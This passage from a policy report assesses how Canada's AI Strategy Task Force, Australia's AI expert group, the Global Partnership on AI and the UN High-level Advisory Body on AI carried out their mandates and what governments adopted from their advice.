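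Solomon defended the short deadline as protection against outdated policy and what he called "committee-itis". "We can't talk ourselves to death on this," he said, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*. The members were to report in November, and the new strategy was to follow before the end of 2025, a year ahead of the earlier plan.

Canada's AI strategy missed Solomon's accelerated date by five months but still came about half a year before the original one. The government published the task force members' reports and its own summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026), and launched the strategy on 4 June, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*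 reports that Solomon had pushed the date back because officials needed time to absorb more than 11,000 public submissions. The public consultation kept to its 30 days, but the time this saved was lost waiting for the government.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, took the February publication as proof that the task force's timetable had been unrealistic, and drew attention to the unequal treatment of the public, which got no extension. The publication date does not prove this about the timetable, because the members may have delivered well before the government published. But the 30-day limit did favour organisations with staff to spare.

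### Eight themes, 32 reports and one summary

The 28 members sent in 32 reports, since some wrote more than one, as ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* explains. Together they fill nearly 350 pages, or about 11 each. All eight themes received recommendations, so coverage by theme is 100 per cent:

| Theme | Example from the members' reports |
|---|---|
| Research and talent | Fast-track immigration for leading researchers |
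| Adoption by industry and government | Government as an early customer for AI products |
| Commercialisation | Reform of research tax incentives |
| Growing Canadian companies | Simpler public procurement and funding |
| Safety and public trust | Independent auditing and trust labels |
| Education and skills | Nationally coordinated AI curricula |
| Infrastructure | Data centres under Canadian control |
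| Security | Stronger encryption and reporting of incidents |

These examples come from the government's summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The summary is less complete on the 26 individual questions. The department asked how much computing capacity under national control Canada would need, but the passage on the task force's infrastructure reports gives no amount. It also asked who was best placed to lead the various efforts to build trust, but the passage on trust names nobody. Individual members may have answered both questions, but this can't be determined from the summary alone.

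The task force never wrote a joint report. Its members could start quickly because they did not have to negotiate a common text, as the EU group had, but the government was left to decide what their advice amounted to. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the department, read all 32 reports and found that "the diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", as quoted in BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*. Members broadly agreed that Canada leads in research and lags in turning it into products, but they disagreed about the remedy, which a minister has to choose.

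The department made its selection partly with AI, using language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the public submissions and the members' reports into themes. Staff then checked and refined the results. The department reported that at least 90 per cent of responses were assigned to the correct category, and said that parts of the summary paraphrase or copy the models' output. The success rate measures only the sorting, so it is little help in judging whether disagreements within a category survived into the final text.

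Geist (2026), another Canadian law professor, argued that many had not. Geist put the task force's reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity, compared the results with the government's version, and concluded that the department had consistently softened direct advice about hard choices into balanced official prose, creating "an illusion of consensus that isn’t really there". Comparing two sets of machine summaries is not conclusive, since models can produce different summaries simply because their instructions differ. But Khan's reading of the originals supports Geist's conclusion, as do the phrases "several experts" and "many reports", which recur throughout the government's summary without names or numbers.

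Scassa also credited the department with publishing the raw data, the members' reports and an explanation of its method, so that anyone could run this check without an access request. This was unusually open compared with the American defence commission, which released its records during a lawsuit.

### Safety and public trust in the Canadian strategy

Four of the 28 members worked on safety and public trust: an engineering dean, the chief AI officer of the Canadian company Cohere, the director of a centre on media and democracy, and a student of law and business. Another member with a safety background, Sam Ramadori of the nonprofit LawZero, worked on security.

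According to the summary, task force members wanted public dashboards, independent audits, labels for trustworthy products, and assessments graded by risk. Joelle Pineau of Cohere wrote that "we must aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI or face a backlash that would lose Canada many of its investments, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. But many members of the public who answered the consultation thought distrust of AI was justified, and asked for strict regulation of generative AI with penalties for breaking the rules.

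Scassa found that these demands grew weaker over the course of the summary. Calls for "meaningful regulation" and accountability appear in the account of what the public said, but in the conclusion the department reported a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy. Scassa described those tools, without a legal framework, as essentially soft law and self-regulation, and thought the consensus suspiciously close to the direction the government was already taking. The criticism slightly overstates the case, because the same conclusion also lists strict liability laws, though under security rather than trust.

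The strategy itself, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), gives safety a more prominent place than the consultation had. Protection of Canadians and their democracy is the first of its six pillars, with ten promised actions. The most concrete is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The government also promised to:

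- update consumer privacy law and introduce online safety laws;
- work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content;
- create a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products;
- work with the companies building the most advanced models to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats.

The certification scheme closely matches the trust labels that members had proposed. The ten actions do not include independent audits, strict liability or a general law on high-risk AI systems, and none of them has a date. The strategy gives the same amount, $50 million, to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI.

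Press coverage on the day of the launch focused on what the strategy lacked. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, contrasted the job targets with the thin section on safety, and Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, called the document "light on timelines and details". The opposition Conservatives and independent experts made similar complaints in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). These criticisms fit the first pillar well but the economic parts less well, because there the government set a target of raising business use of AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 and projected up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

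The government therefore adopted much of the task force's work, but it is hard to credit this to any one member. Its strategy includes free AI training, a national supercomputer and government purchases from Canadian AI firms, and the reports contain similar proposals for all three. Because the 32 reports made conflicting recommendations, the government could have found support for many different strategies.

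### What civil society objected to

Critics first objected to the task force's membership. Scassa told the Canadian radio station CKOM that it was "skewed towards industry voices", and that AI's risks to culture, the environment and the workforce deserved more attention. The official list partly supports the first point. All three members assigned to commercialisation ran companies, and by this report's count about a dozen of the 28 members came from businesses or investment firms. Half of the members worked on research, adoption, commercialisation or company growth.

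Black academics wrote to the government to protest that the task force had no Black member, although biased AI systems are known to cause discrimination. The government then added a law student, which Scassa described as a hurried response.

In a separate open letter, civil society organisations asked for more time and fairer representation, and said the public survey was slanted towards certain outcomes. They also complained that the members included no civil society groups or human rights experts. The complaint about civil society is overstated, because the members included a researcher from a public-sector union and the head of the First Nations Technology Council. The complaint about human rights experts is more convincing, because no member's listed position mentions human rights. The signatories boycotted the official process, and several organised a rival "People's Consultation on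 AI", described in BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, which took submissions until 15 March 2026.

The strongest of these complaints concern the mandate. Neither the environment nor culture was among the eight themes, so the task force could have fulfilled its mandate completely without addressing them. Members of the public raised both anyway, warning about the energy and water that data centres consume and about AI companies using creative work without consent or payment.

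### Australia: a temporary group and a permanent one that stalled

Australia's expert group is the hardest to assess against its mandate because it published no report of its own. In February 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed 12 experts in law, ethics and technology to advise the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability for AI, including possible mandatory rules for high-risk uses. The appointment was temporary, initially until the end of June. In the May 2024 budget, the government announced funding for a lasting AI advisory body.

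In September 2024 the department published a paper proposing ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing before release, informing people when AI affects them, and clear responsibility inside organisations. The government had therefore responded within months to all three subjects in the temporary group's mandate. But the paper is the department's, and outsiders cannot tell which parts the experts wrote, supported or opposed, so they can't calculate how much of its mandate the group covered.

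The permanent body appears never to have met. By the time the government published its National AI Plan in December 2025, the minister had changed, and the government had turned to existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead of the separate mandatory guardrails. It may have let the plan for a permanent body lapse because an institute with its own technical staff made an outside panel seem less necessary. But the institute would not give independent experts a standing place from which to disagree with the government, as such a panel would.

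### The four bodies side by side

| Body | Who wrote the mandate | Time allowed | Coverage | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German study commission | The Bundestag, by a resolution of four party groups | About two years | Not calculated; social security passed on | A government reply on the early recommendations; later effect unclear |
| Swedish AI Commission | The government, by directive | Almost 19 months, of which the roadmap took under 12 | At least 8 of 11 tasks (73 per cent) | A national strategy and a study of the proposed AI workshop |
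| Canadian AI Strategy Task Force | The minister for AI | About one month | 8 of 8 themes (100 per cent) | A national strategy with many matching measures, but few binding rules on AI |
| Australian AI expert group | The industry minister | About four and a half months at first | Cannot be calculated; no report of its own | Ten proposed guardrails, which the government later set aside |

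## The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 without a binding treaty. Its experts studied AI and ran practical projects in working groups. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the AI programme of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that researches economic policy and sets common standards for it.

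Canada and France originally planned a panel that would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.

### The plan for a climate-style panel

Hundreds of scientists review published evidence for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Under the panel's rules, its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

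Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). In December 2018, at a G7 conference, they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and to write reports and assessments at members' request. The panel would look at AI from six angles, including scientific advances, economic change and geopolitics.

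Early drafts gave the panel's conclusions some weight. Under the French government's organisational sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" its conclusions. The Government of Canada's May 2019 draft, *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), would have had participants build the panel into a "global point of reference" and review it within three years of its launch. A Nature editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), argued that the panel needed protection from undue influence.

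The United States was the only G7 country to stay out of the partnership. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), a WIRED article, reports that Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, feared the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, France's digital minister, answered that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model of AI. His answer probably confirmed the American worry, because a body that helps set common rules does more than the IPCC.

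The United States joined in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that officials had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). He also presented the partnership as a check on China.

By then the panel had been renamed a partnership. Andrew Wyckoff, a former senior OECD official, wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that US membership led to the new name, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, before the United States had joined. Canada and France may have changed the name to persuade the United States to join, which would fit both accounts.

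### The working groups and the bodies around them

In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders set out to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. They named four themes, each with its own working group, and also asked the experts to look into AI's uses against COVID-19. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that Yoshua Bengio would co-chair the group on responsible AI.

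Two national centres supported the groups. GPAI assigned the groups on responsible AI and on data governance to CEIMIA in Montreal, and the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation to Inria, a French research institute, in Paris. Japan later added a centre in Tokyo.

A small secretariat at the OECD in Paris served the member governments. Under the *Terms of Reference* that GPAI members approved in November 2022, the secretariat had to stay out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work.

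Experts in a working group proposed each project, a steering committee of six government representatives and six experts put it into a work plan, and a council of all the member governments approved the plan. The experts then had sole responsibility for the result, which carried a disclaimer about whose views it expressed. Any member government could veto a significant collaboration with an outside organisation.

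GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the number of experts at 100 to 150. They were unpaid and gave about six to eight hours a month, or roughly two working weeks a year.

### Two readings of the mandate

According to Wyckoff, the experts joined believing they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments would make policy elsewhere, at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out that policy.

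The 2022 terms support the governments' reading more clearly. Paragraph 7 commits GPAI to focus on applying AI and putting existing principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It also excludes work on national defence.

But the experts had grounds for their reading. The 2018 mandate included guiding AI policy, and according to the partnership's 2021 FAQ, experts would develop "annual reports and recommendations". Even the 2022 terms allowed working groups to make practical recommendations, and ministers to issue their own recommendations based on the experts' work. A recommendation on how hospitals should adopt AI, for example, could count as practical advice or as health policy.

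The confusion about GPAI's role persisted. In the annual report published in November 2022, the outgoing chair of the expert group said GPAI's role was to uphold global accountability and "set the standards" for the use of AI. That same month, the members approved terms that kept GPAI away from high-level norms.

The terms also kept a remnant of the original plan. Under them, GPAI assesses the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI's impacts "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", and they mention options for "adaptation and mitigation". The IPCC describes its own task in nearly the same words. But the terms do not provide for teams of authors like the IPCC's to review the literature on a regular cycle, and volunteers with two weeks a year could hardly have done such a review alongside their projects.

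### Three projects

Some of the published work fits the experts' reading. In November 2021 the responsible AI group issued recommendations to governments on AI and climate change, written with the research network Climate Change AI. They covered both the use of AI to cut emissions and the emissions AI causes. The recommendations are policy advice, although a defender of the governments' reading could say that they concern the application of AI and so stay within the terms.

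A second project went further and proposed a legal rule. In 2023, its experts on social media governance proposed that companies should not release a generative model to the public without a reliable way of detecting its output. The EU's AI Act now contains a similar rule, which requires providers to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. The experts may have influenced the Act, since legislators were still negotiating it in 2023. But leading AI companies promised the White House that July to develop watermarks, so the idea had other sources too.

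The innovation group's work for small and medium-sized companies is closer to what the governments wanted. The group built a prototype web portal to help such companies adopt AI. The portal contains no policy recommendations, and the obvious measure of its success would be how many companies used it. Uptake remains uncoded for both the portal and the climate recommendations.

### The partnership under the five-part test

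The founders named five subjects (the four themes and COVID-19), and the working groups published on all of them. The sixth mandate item, assessing AI's impacts, is left uncoded because the experts' annual reports may contain parts of it. Coverage is therefore at least five out of six, or 83 per cent. This standard is easy to meet because the founders set no questions on the themes.

The partnership also delivered its regular products. The experts held their first plenary in December 2020, as the founders had promised. The terms required the experts to write an annual report that brought their work together and assessed trends in AI, and they published one in 2022 and another, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), a year later. The 2022 terms allowed reports, tools, datasets "or other outputs", so almost any form of output would have met them.

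### Wyckoff's diagnosis

GPAI could meet a mandate this loose and still disappoint its members. Wyckoff blamed three weaknesses:

- **Structure.** The centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France controlled it. Outside organisations, including the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.
- **Money.** The founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it nearly impossible to pay another government's centre. The uncertainty led to high staff turnover.
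- **Mission.** The two readings of the mandate frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Wyckoff thought this the most fundamental problem.

Wyckoff did credit the partnership with nearly doubling its membership to 29 in four years, and called this its most demonstrable success.

Wyckoff's career is a reason to read the article with caution, since it favours the OECD's AI work over GPAI's and welcomes a merger that put the OECD in charge. Still, the partnership's documents support much of his diagnosis. By 2024 each member was contributing €54,000 a year to the secretariat, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. Wyckoff thought a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPAI, because Canada, France and Japan paid for the centres separately, but the gap is still large.

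The claim about useful outputs has less evidence behind it. Wyckoff did not list or count the projects, and "useful" is more a judgement about uptake than about delivery. The article also compares GPAI's outputs with OECD products such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, but governments had told GPAI not to do that kind of policy groundwork.

People inside the partnership described it more favourably. The outgoing chair wrote in the 2022 annual report that GPAI had shown what governments, companies, academics and civil society could achieve together. Tennison, an expert member, described the task in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance* as advancing research and pilot projects, so at least some experts shared the governments' practical view from early on. The centres also share that view and, according to the OECD's *About the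 Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, "translate policy into practice" through applied projects. These accounts suggest that experts were not united against governments, but they come from people describing their own work and do not show who used it.

### The merger with the OECD

The merger came after talks on a new agreement for the OECD to host the secretariat collapsed in 2023. The existing agreement was due to end that December. The members extended it by six months and asked a working group to find a lasting model. According to a concept note (GPAI, 2024), the group proposed either keeping the structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. The members chose the second option and announced it in New Delhi in July 2024.

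| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus of all members |
| Experts' role in governance | Half the seats on a steering committee with powers of decision | Observers in the plenary; seats on a steering group that takes no decisions |
| Reports under GPAI's name | Experts had sole responsibility | The secretariat drafts with experts; governments approve |
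| Money for the secretariat | Voluntary contributions in equal shares, €54,000 each by 2024 | The OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it |
| National centres | Supported all the working groups | Propose and lead projects; their own countries still pay for them |

The new arrangement dealt with the weaknesses that Wyckoff described. GPAI now has a steadier budget and can publish policy analysis and guidance under its name, as well as practical tools. The experts who had wanted a route into policymaking got one, but governments decide by consensus what is published, so a single member can hold up a report it dislikes. This gives the experts much less independence than Nature's editorial had asked for.

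Experts can still publish work that governments have not approved, but it appears under a separate, affiliated brand. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. The partnership's budget does not fund this work. A national centre can fund a project itself, but an expert without a centre's backing would have to find the money elsewhere.

Most of the founding tasks survive in some form. The OECD's website still lists all four working-group themes, and the centres still run applied projects. The work on COVID-19 ended with the emergency. The concept note does not include the experts' annual report or the IPCC-style assessment, and a new United Nations panel has since taken up the idea of a scientific assessment of AI.

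### What the merged body has delivered

The merged partnership started with 44 members. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now lists 46 countries and the European Union as members, and more than 500 experts in its community. Malta and Saudi Arabia are the newest members. Applicants have to show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The existing members must have interpreted this condition loosely when they admitted Saudi Arabia.

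Under the concept note, ministers were expected to issue a statement or declaration at each annual council meeting, but the latest one listed in OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is from Belgrade in December 2024. When ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the co-chairs issued a summary of the discussion instead.

In that summary, GPAI (2026) named six key projects. At least three have produced something that outsiders can check:

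- **Company reports on risk.** Under the Hiroshima framework, which grew out of a G7 initiative, developers of advanced AI voluntarily report how they manage its risks. Companies do use it, since OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses what they submitted under the second version.
- **A policy toolkit.** Governments can use this online tool to map their own AI policies, set priorities and look up examples from other countries.
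- **Agentic AI.** These are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions about how they deploy and govern such systems.

The other three projects are better data on policy, computing power and investment; a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI; and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

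All this is closer to the governments' reading of the old mandate than to the experts'. It is also hard to say how much of it the partnership added. According to its own timeline, the OECD opened its AI policy observatory in 2020 and published a framework for comparing tools for trustworthy AI in 2021, so two of the six projects extend work it was doing before the merger. The paper on agentic AI lists the OECD as its author and GPAI among its keywords.

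## The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

The founders of the Global Partnership had to agree among themselves on what it was for. The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI needed the approval of only one official. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, announced it on 26 October 2023, and its terms of reference fit on a single page. They gave the body three main instructions:

- Analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations on it, consulting governments, companies, academics and civil society.
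- Submit a first report by 31 December 2023 with "a high-level analysis of options".
- Deliver a follow-up report by 31 August 2024. It "may provide detailed recommendations" on what a new international AI agency would do, what form it would take and when it would be set up.

An agency is the most specific subject in the terms, but the word "may" made designing one optional. The terms also required the body to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which a strong agency would constrain.

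The UN AI Advisory Body's two reports are both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The first came out on 21 December 2023, ten days before its deadline, according to the United Nations press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The second came out on 19 September 2024, 19 days after its deadline. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* gives the September date.

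| Mandate item | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of options | Seven functions that international institutions should perform | Answered, narrowly |
| Recommendations on governance | Seven proposals | Answered |
| A new agency's functions, form and timelines (optional) | Advice against an agency for now; six possible functions | Answered, narrowly |
| Wide consultation | More than 250 written submissions; 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts | Answered |

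Coverage is 100 per cent, but two of the four items were coded generously. In the interim report, the body described what institutions should do but expressly left their form to the next phase. In the final report, it gave no form or timetable for an agency, though its advice against creating one still counts as an answer. If both items were coded only as mentions, coverage would fall to 50 per cent. The body also followed the required form, providing an analysis first and then recommendations.

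### From seven functions to seven recommendations

In the interim report, the body ordered its functions by "hardness", from sharing knowledge to enforcing rules, and estimated how long institutions would need to take on each one.

| Function in the interim report | Estimated time | Treatment in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular assessment of AI's direction and effects | 6–12 months | A scientific panel |
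| 2. Compatible rules, through a global framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 months | A twice-yearly policy dialogue, without the framework |
| 3. Common standards for safety and risk management | 12–24 months | A standards exchange |
| 4. Support for developing and using AI, including liability rules | 12–24 months | A capacity network, fund and data framework, without the liability rules |
| 5. Collaboration on talent, computing power and data | 12–24 months | The same three proposals |
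| 6. Monitoring risks, reporting incidents and responding to emergencies | Over 36 months | Voluntary sharing of incidents in the policy dialogue; the rest left to a possible agency |
| 7. Norms, compliance and accountability | 24 to over 36 months | Discussion in the policy dialogue; verification and enforcement left to a possible agency |

The seventh recommendation, for an AI office in the UN Secretariat, matched none of the functions listed in the interim report. In that report, however, the body had wanted a "new organizational structure" for coordination and supervision. The office it recommended would coordinate but have no supervisory powers. The body described it as "light" and "agile", and as the "glue" between the other six proposals.

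Even the softer functions were scaled back. The body had first suggested expert findings on AI every six months, but the proposed panel would publish its main report once a year. The body had also wanted someone to rate existing and forthcoming AI models on a scale from low risk to "untenable". The panel's proposed mandate omits that task and covers AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties in general. The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and look for gaps, but would not set standards itself.

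The largest change concerned binding rules. In December 2023 the members wrote that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed" and that self-regulation would not be enough. They listed off-switches and a shared emergency response capacity among the measures that states might develop. None of the seven recommendations they made nine months later would impose a binding duty on a company or a state.

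### Why the body did not recommend an agency

The UN AI Advisory Body gave two main reasons for not proposing a new agency. Feedback on its interim report was that treaty obligations would have to come before any institution to enforce them, and that the case for such institutions "was not yet made". Governments had also shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". The members therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Carme Artigas, the co-chair, confirmed that they had not proposed a new agency, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. GZERO Media belongs to the consultancy of Ian Bremmer, another member of the body.

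The argument about treaties is partly right, since inspectors need rules to inspect against. But the body did not recommend negotiating general obligations for AI either, so it did not address the lack of rules. The argument about governments' appetite for an agency is a judgement about what they would accept, and it doesn't show that the world can do without one. Feedback was also more divided than those two reasons suggest. Respondents largely confirmed that the world needed all seven functions, and some asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

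The body probably left out monitoring and enforcement because the programme covered only one year, and it had estimated that they would take more than three years to set up. It could still have recommended that governments start preparing for them.

Instead, the body ended its final report with reflections on an agency that states might want later. Such an agency could issue safety standards, monitor systems that threaten peace or human rights, and investigate incidents. It could also verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

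The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States in the nuclear regime accept safeguards against weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The advisory body's members thought the comparison with AI had clear limits. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, largely under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is a loose category of software with very wide uses, and private companies develop much of it. The international agencies for aviation and shipping are also imperfect models, because those industries can separate civilian from military uses more easily. Bodies that police financial risk work without a treaty, partly by damaging the reputation of countries that ignore their standards.

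The body named three developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members thought absent from the systems of 2024.

The advisory body proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left any decision to governments. None of the three triggers has a measurable threshold, so governments could argue indefinitely about whether AI had reached one. The members warned that if states wait for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". Their own historical example adds to this concern, because controls on chemical weapons took 94 years to develop, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

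### Military use and the most severe risks

The terms of reference neither mention nor exclude military AI or catastrophic risk, so the body's mandate did not require it to cover either subject.

The body chose to address military use of AI. It held three expert sessions on peace and security, more than on any other subject, and gave the topic a one-page box in the final report. Its advice on military use is firmer than anything in the seven recommendations. It said that machines should not make "kill decisions" and that states should draw clear red lines around unlawful uses, including reliance on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. It counted 120 countries in support of a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged states to heed the call to finish negotiating one by 2026.

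The body declined to recommend the agency named in its terms of reference, but called for a treaty on a subject they did not mention. It probably found the treaty easier to support because the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had already asked for it. The call appeared in a box in the report, which has less standing than a numbered recommendation. The body also wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses, so none of its proposed institutions would be responsible for following up the military advice.

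The Advisory Body was more cautious about a loss of control over AI. In the interim report, its members wrote that they could not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control", and during consultations they asked what should trigger a red line. In the final report, they focused on near-term risks and said they did not know whether the optimistic or pessimistic predictions were more likely. They called trying to make a complete, permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who is vulnerable to each harm, such as children or marginalised communities.

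The evidence they commissioned also focused on the near term. In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office polled 348 experts from 68 countries about harms over the following 18 months. Three-quarters were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways. Because the survey covered only 18 months, it provides little evidence about systems that developers might build in five or ten years. At the discussion that GZERO Media reported, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called loss of control the biggest challenge in governing AI.

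### Who sat on the body, and how fast it worked

The body's terms of reference required a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. The 39 members came from 33 countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists among them a minister from the United Arab Emirates and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university. Virginia Dignum, who had belonged to the EU's expert group, was also a member.

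Critics objected to industry influence on the EU group, and the same objection applies here. The other co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google, and the members included executives from Microsoft and OpenAI. Guterres partly addressed this at the launch. According to the United Nations, members would serve in a personal capacity, and he had asked them to consult "widely, extensively and transparently". An employer can't instruct a member who serves in a personal capacity, but the member may still share the employer's outlook. The final report represents a majority consensus, so no single company could have vetoed it. No public evidence shows who argued for or against an agency.

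The small staff that supported the body had a stake in one of its recommendations, though the recommendation may well have been right. The staff worked in the office of the UN technology envoy. The body recommended a new AI office in the UN Secretariat, and governments then agreed to build a new office out of the envoy's.

Other criticism concerned the UN's role. Tech Policy Press's *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* asked whether the UN should build new institutions, help existing ones adapt their rules, or merely act as "a kind of global scold". The body in effect replied that other forums leave out most of the world. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. This is a strong argument for holding discussions at the UN, but it doesn't show that the UN could enforce anything.

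The body had less than a year from its launch to its final report, and Türk called the report's completion a "minor miracle". The pace limited its work. For example, the members said that the full details of their data framework were beyond their scope. But a slower body would have missed its best opportunity, because member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out.

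### What governments put into the Compact

Three days was too little time for the published report to reshape a text that nearly 200 governments had to accept. Any influence more likely came through the interim report and the body's briefings to governments. The body had defined its first function as assessing "the future directions and implications of" AI, and the Compact's list of AI commitments, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, opens with the same words. Governments also referred by name to the body's proposal for a global fund, so they knew of at least that recommendation before they adopted the text.

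| Recommendation | In the Compact | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted | At work; first report presented in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted, without a commitment to two meetings a year | First session held in July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | Replaced by a call for standards organisations to collaborate | Uncoded |
| Capacity network | Replaced by support for partnerships and existing mechanisms | Uncoded |
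| Global fund | Replaced by a request for voluntary financing options | Options report submitted in July 2025 |
| Data framework | Absent from the section on AI | Uncoded |
| AI office | Widened into an office for digital cooperation | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at work |

The scientific panel and the policy dialogue fared best of the advisory body's proposals. The Compact left their rules to further negotiations, which began in January 2025 and had reached a fifth reading of the draft by May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the rules on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, and gave the panel 40 members, within the range of 30 to 50 that the advisory body had suggested.

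Governments narrowed the scope of the panel and the dialogue. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a July 2025 draft, confined both to non-military AI, so the advisory body's advice on weapons fell outside their scope.

UN members formally launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, but its first session did not take place until 6 and 7 July 2026. That was almost 22 months after the advisory body had proposed two meetings a year. At the session, participants heard a presentation of the panel's first report, Inter Press Service reported. The Compact commits governments to sharing good practice on AI but does not mention sharing incidents, which was the only part of the monitoring function that the body had kept.

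In the Compact, governments accepted the body's aims on standards and capacity but created no new institution for either. They called for compatible standards that uphold safety and human rights, but did not assign anyone to keep the register the body had proposed. On capacity, they promised to use existing UN mechanisms and encouraged partnerships to widen access to training, open models and computing power. The body had wanted a network of UN-affiliated centres to provide these directly.

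**The global fund.** The body had estimated that closing the worst gaps would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. Governments asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary financing. The resulting paper, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop advanced models. For the lowest tiers, it suggests a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and funded by domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid, because private investors would expect too little return. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises the aim as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country.

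The United Nations' progress page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists a single milestone, the submission of the paper, and marks it "Completed". That is accurate, because governments had requested only a paper. This shows how a body's recommendation can be reduced to a task that officials can finish without anyone providing money.

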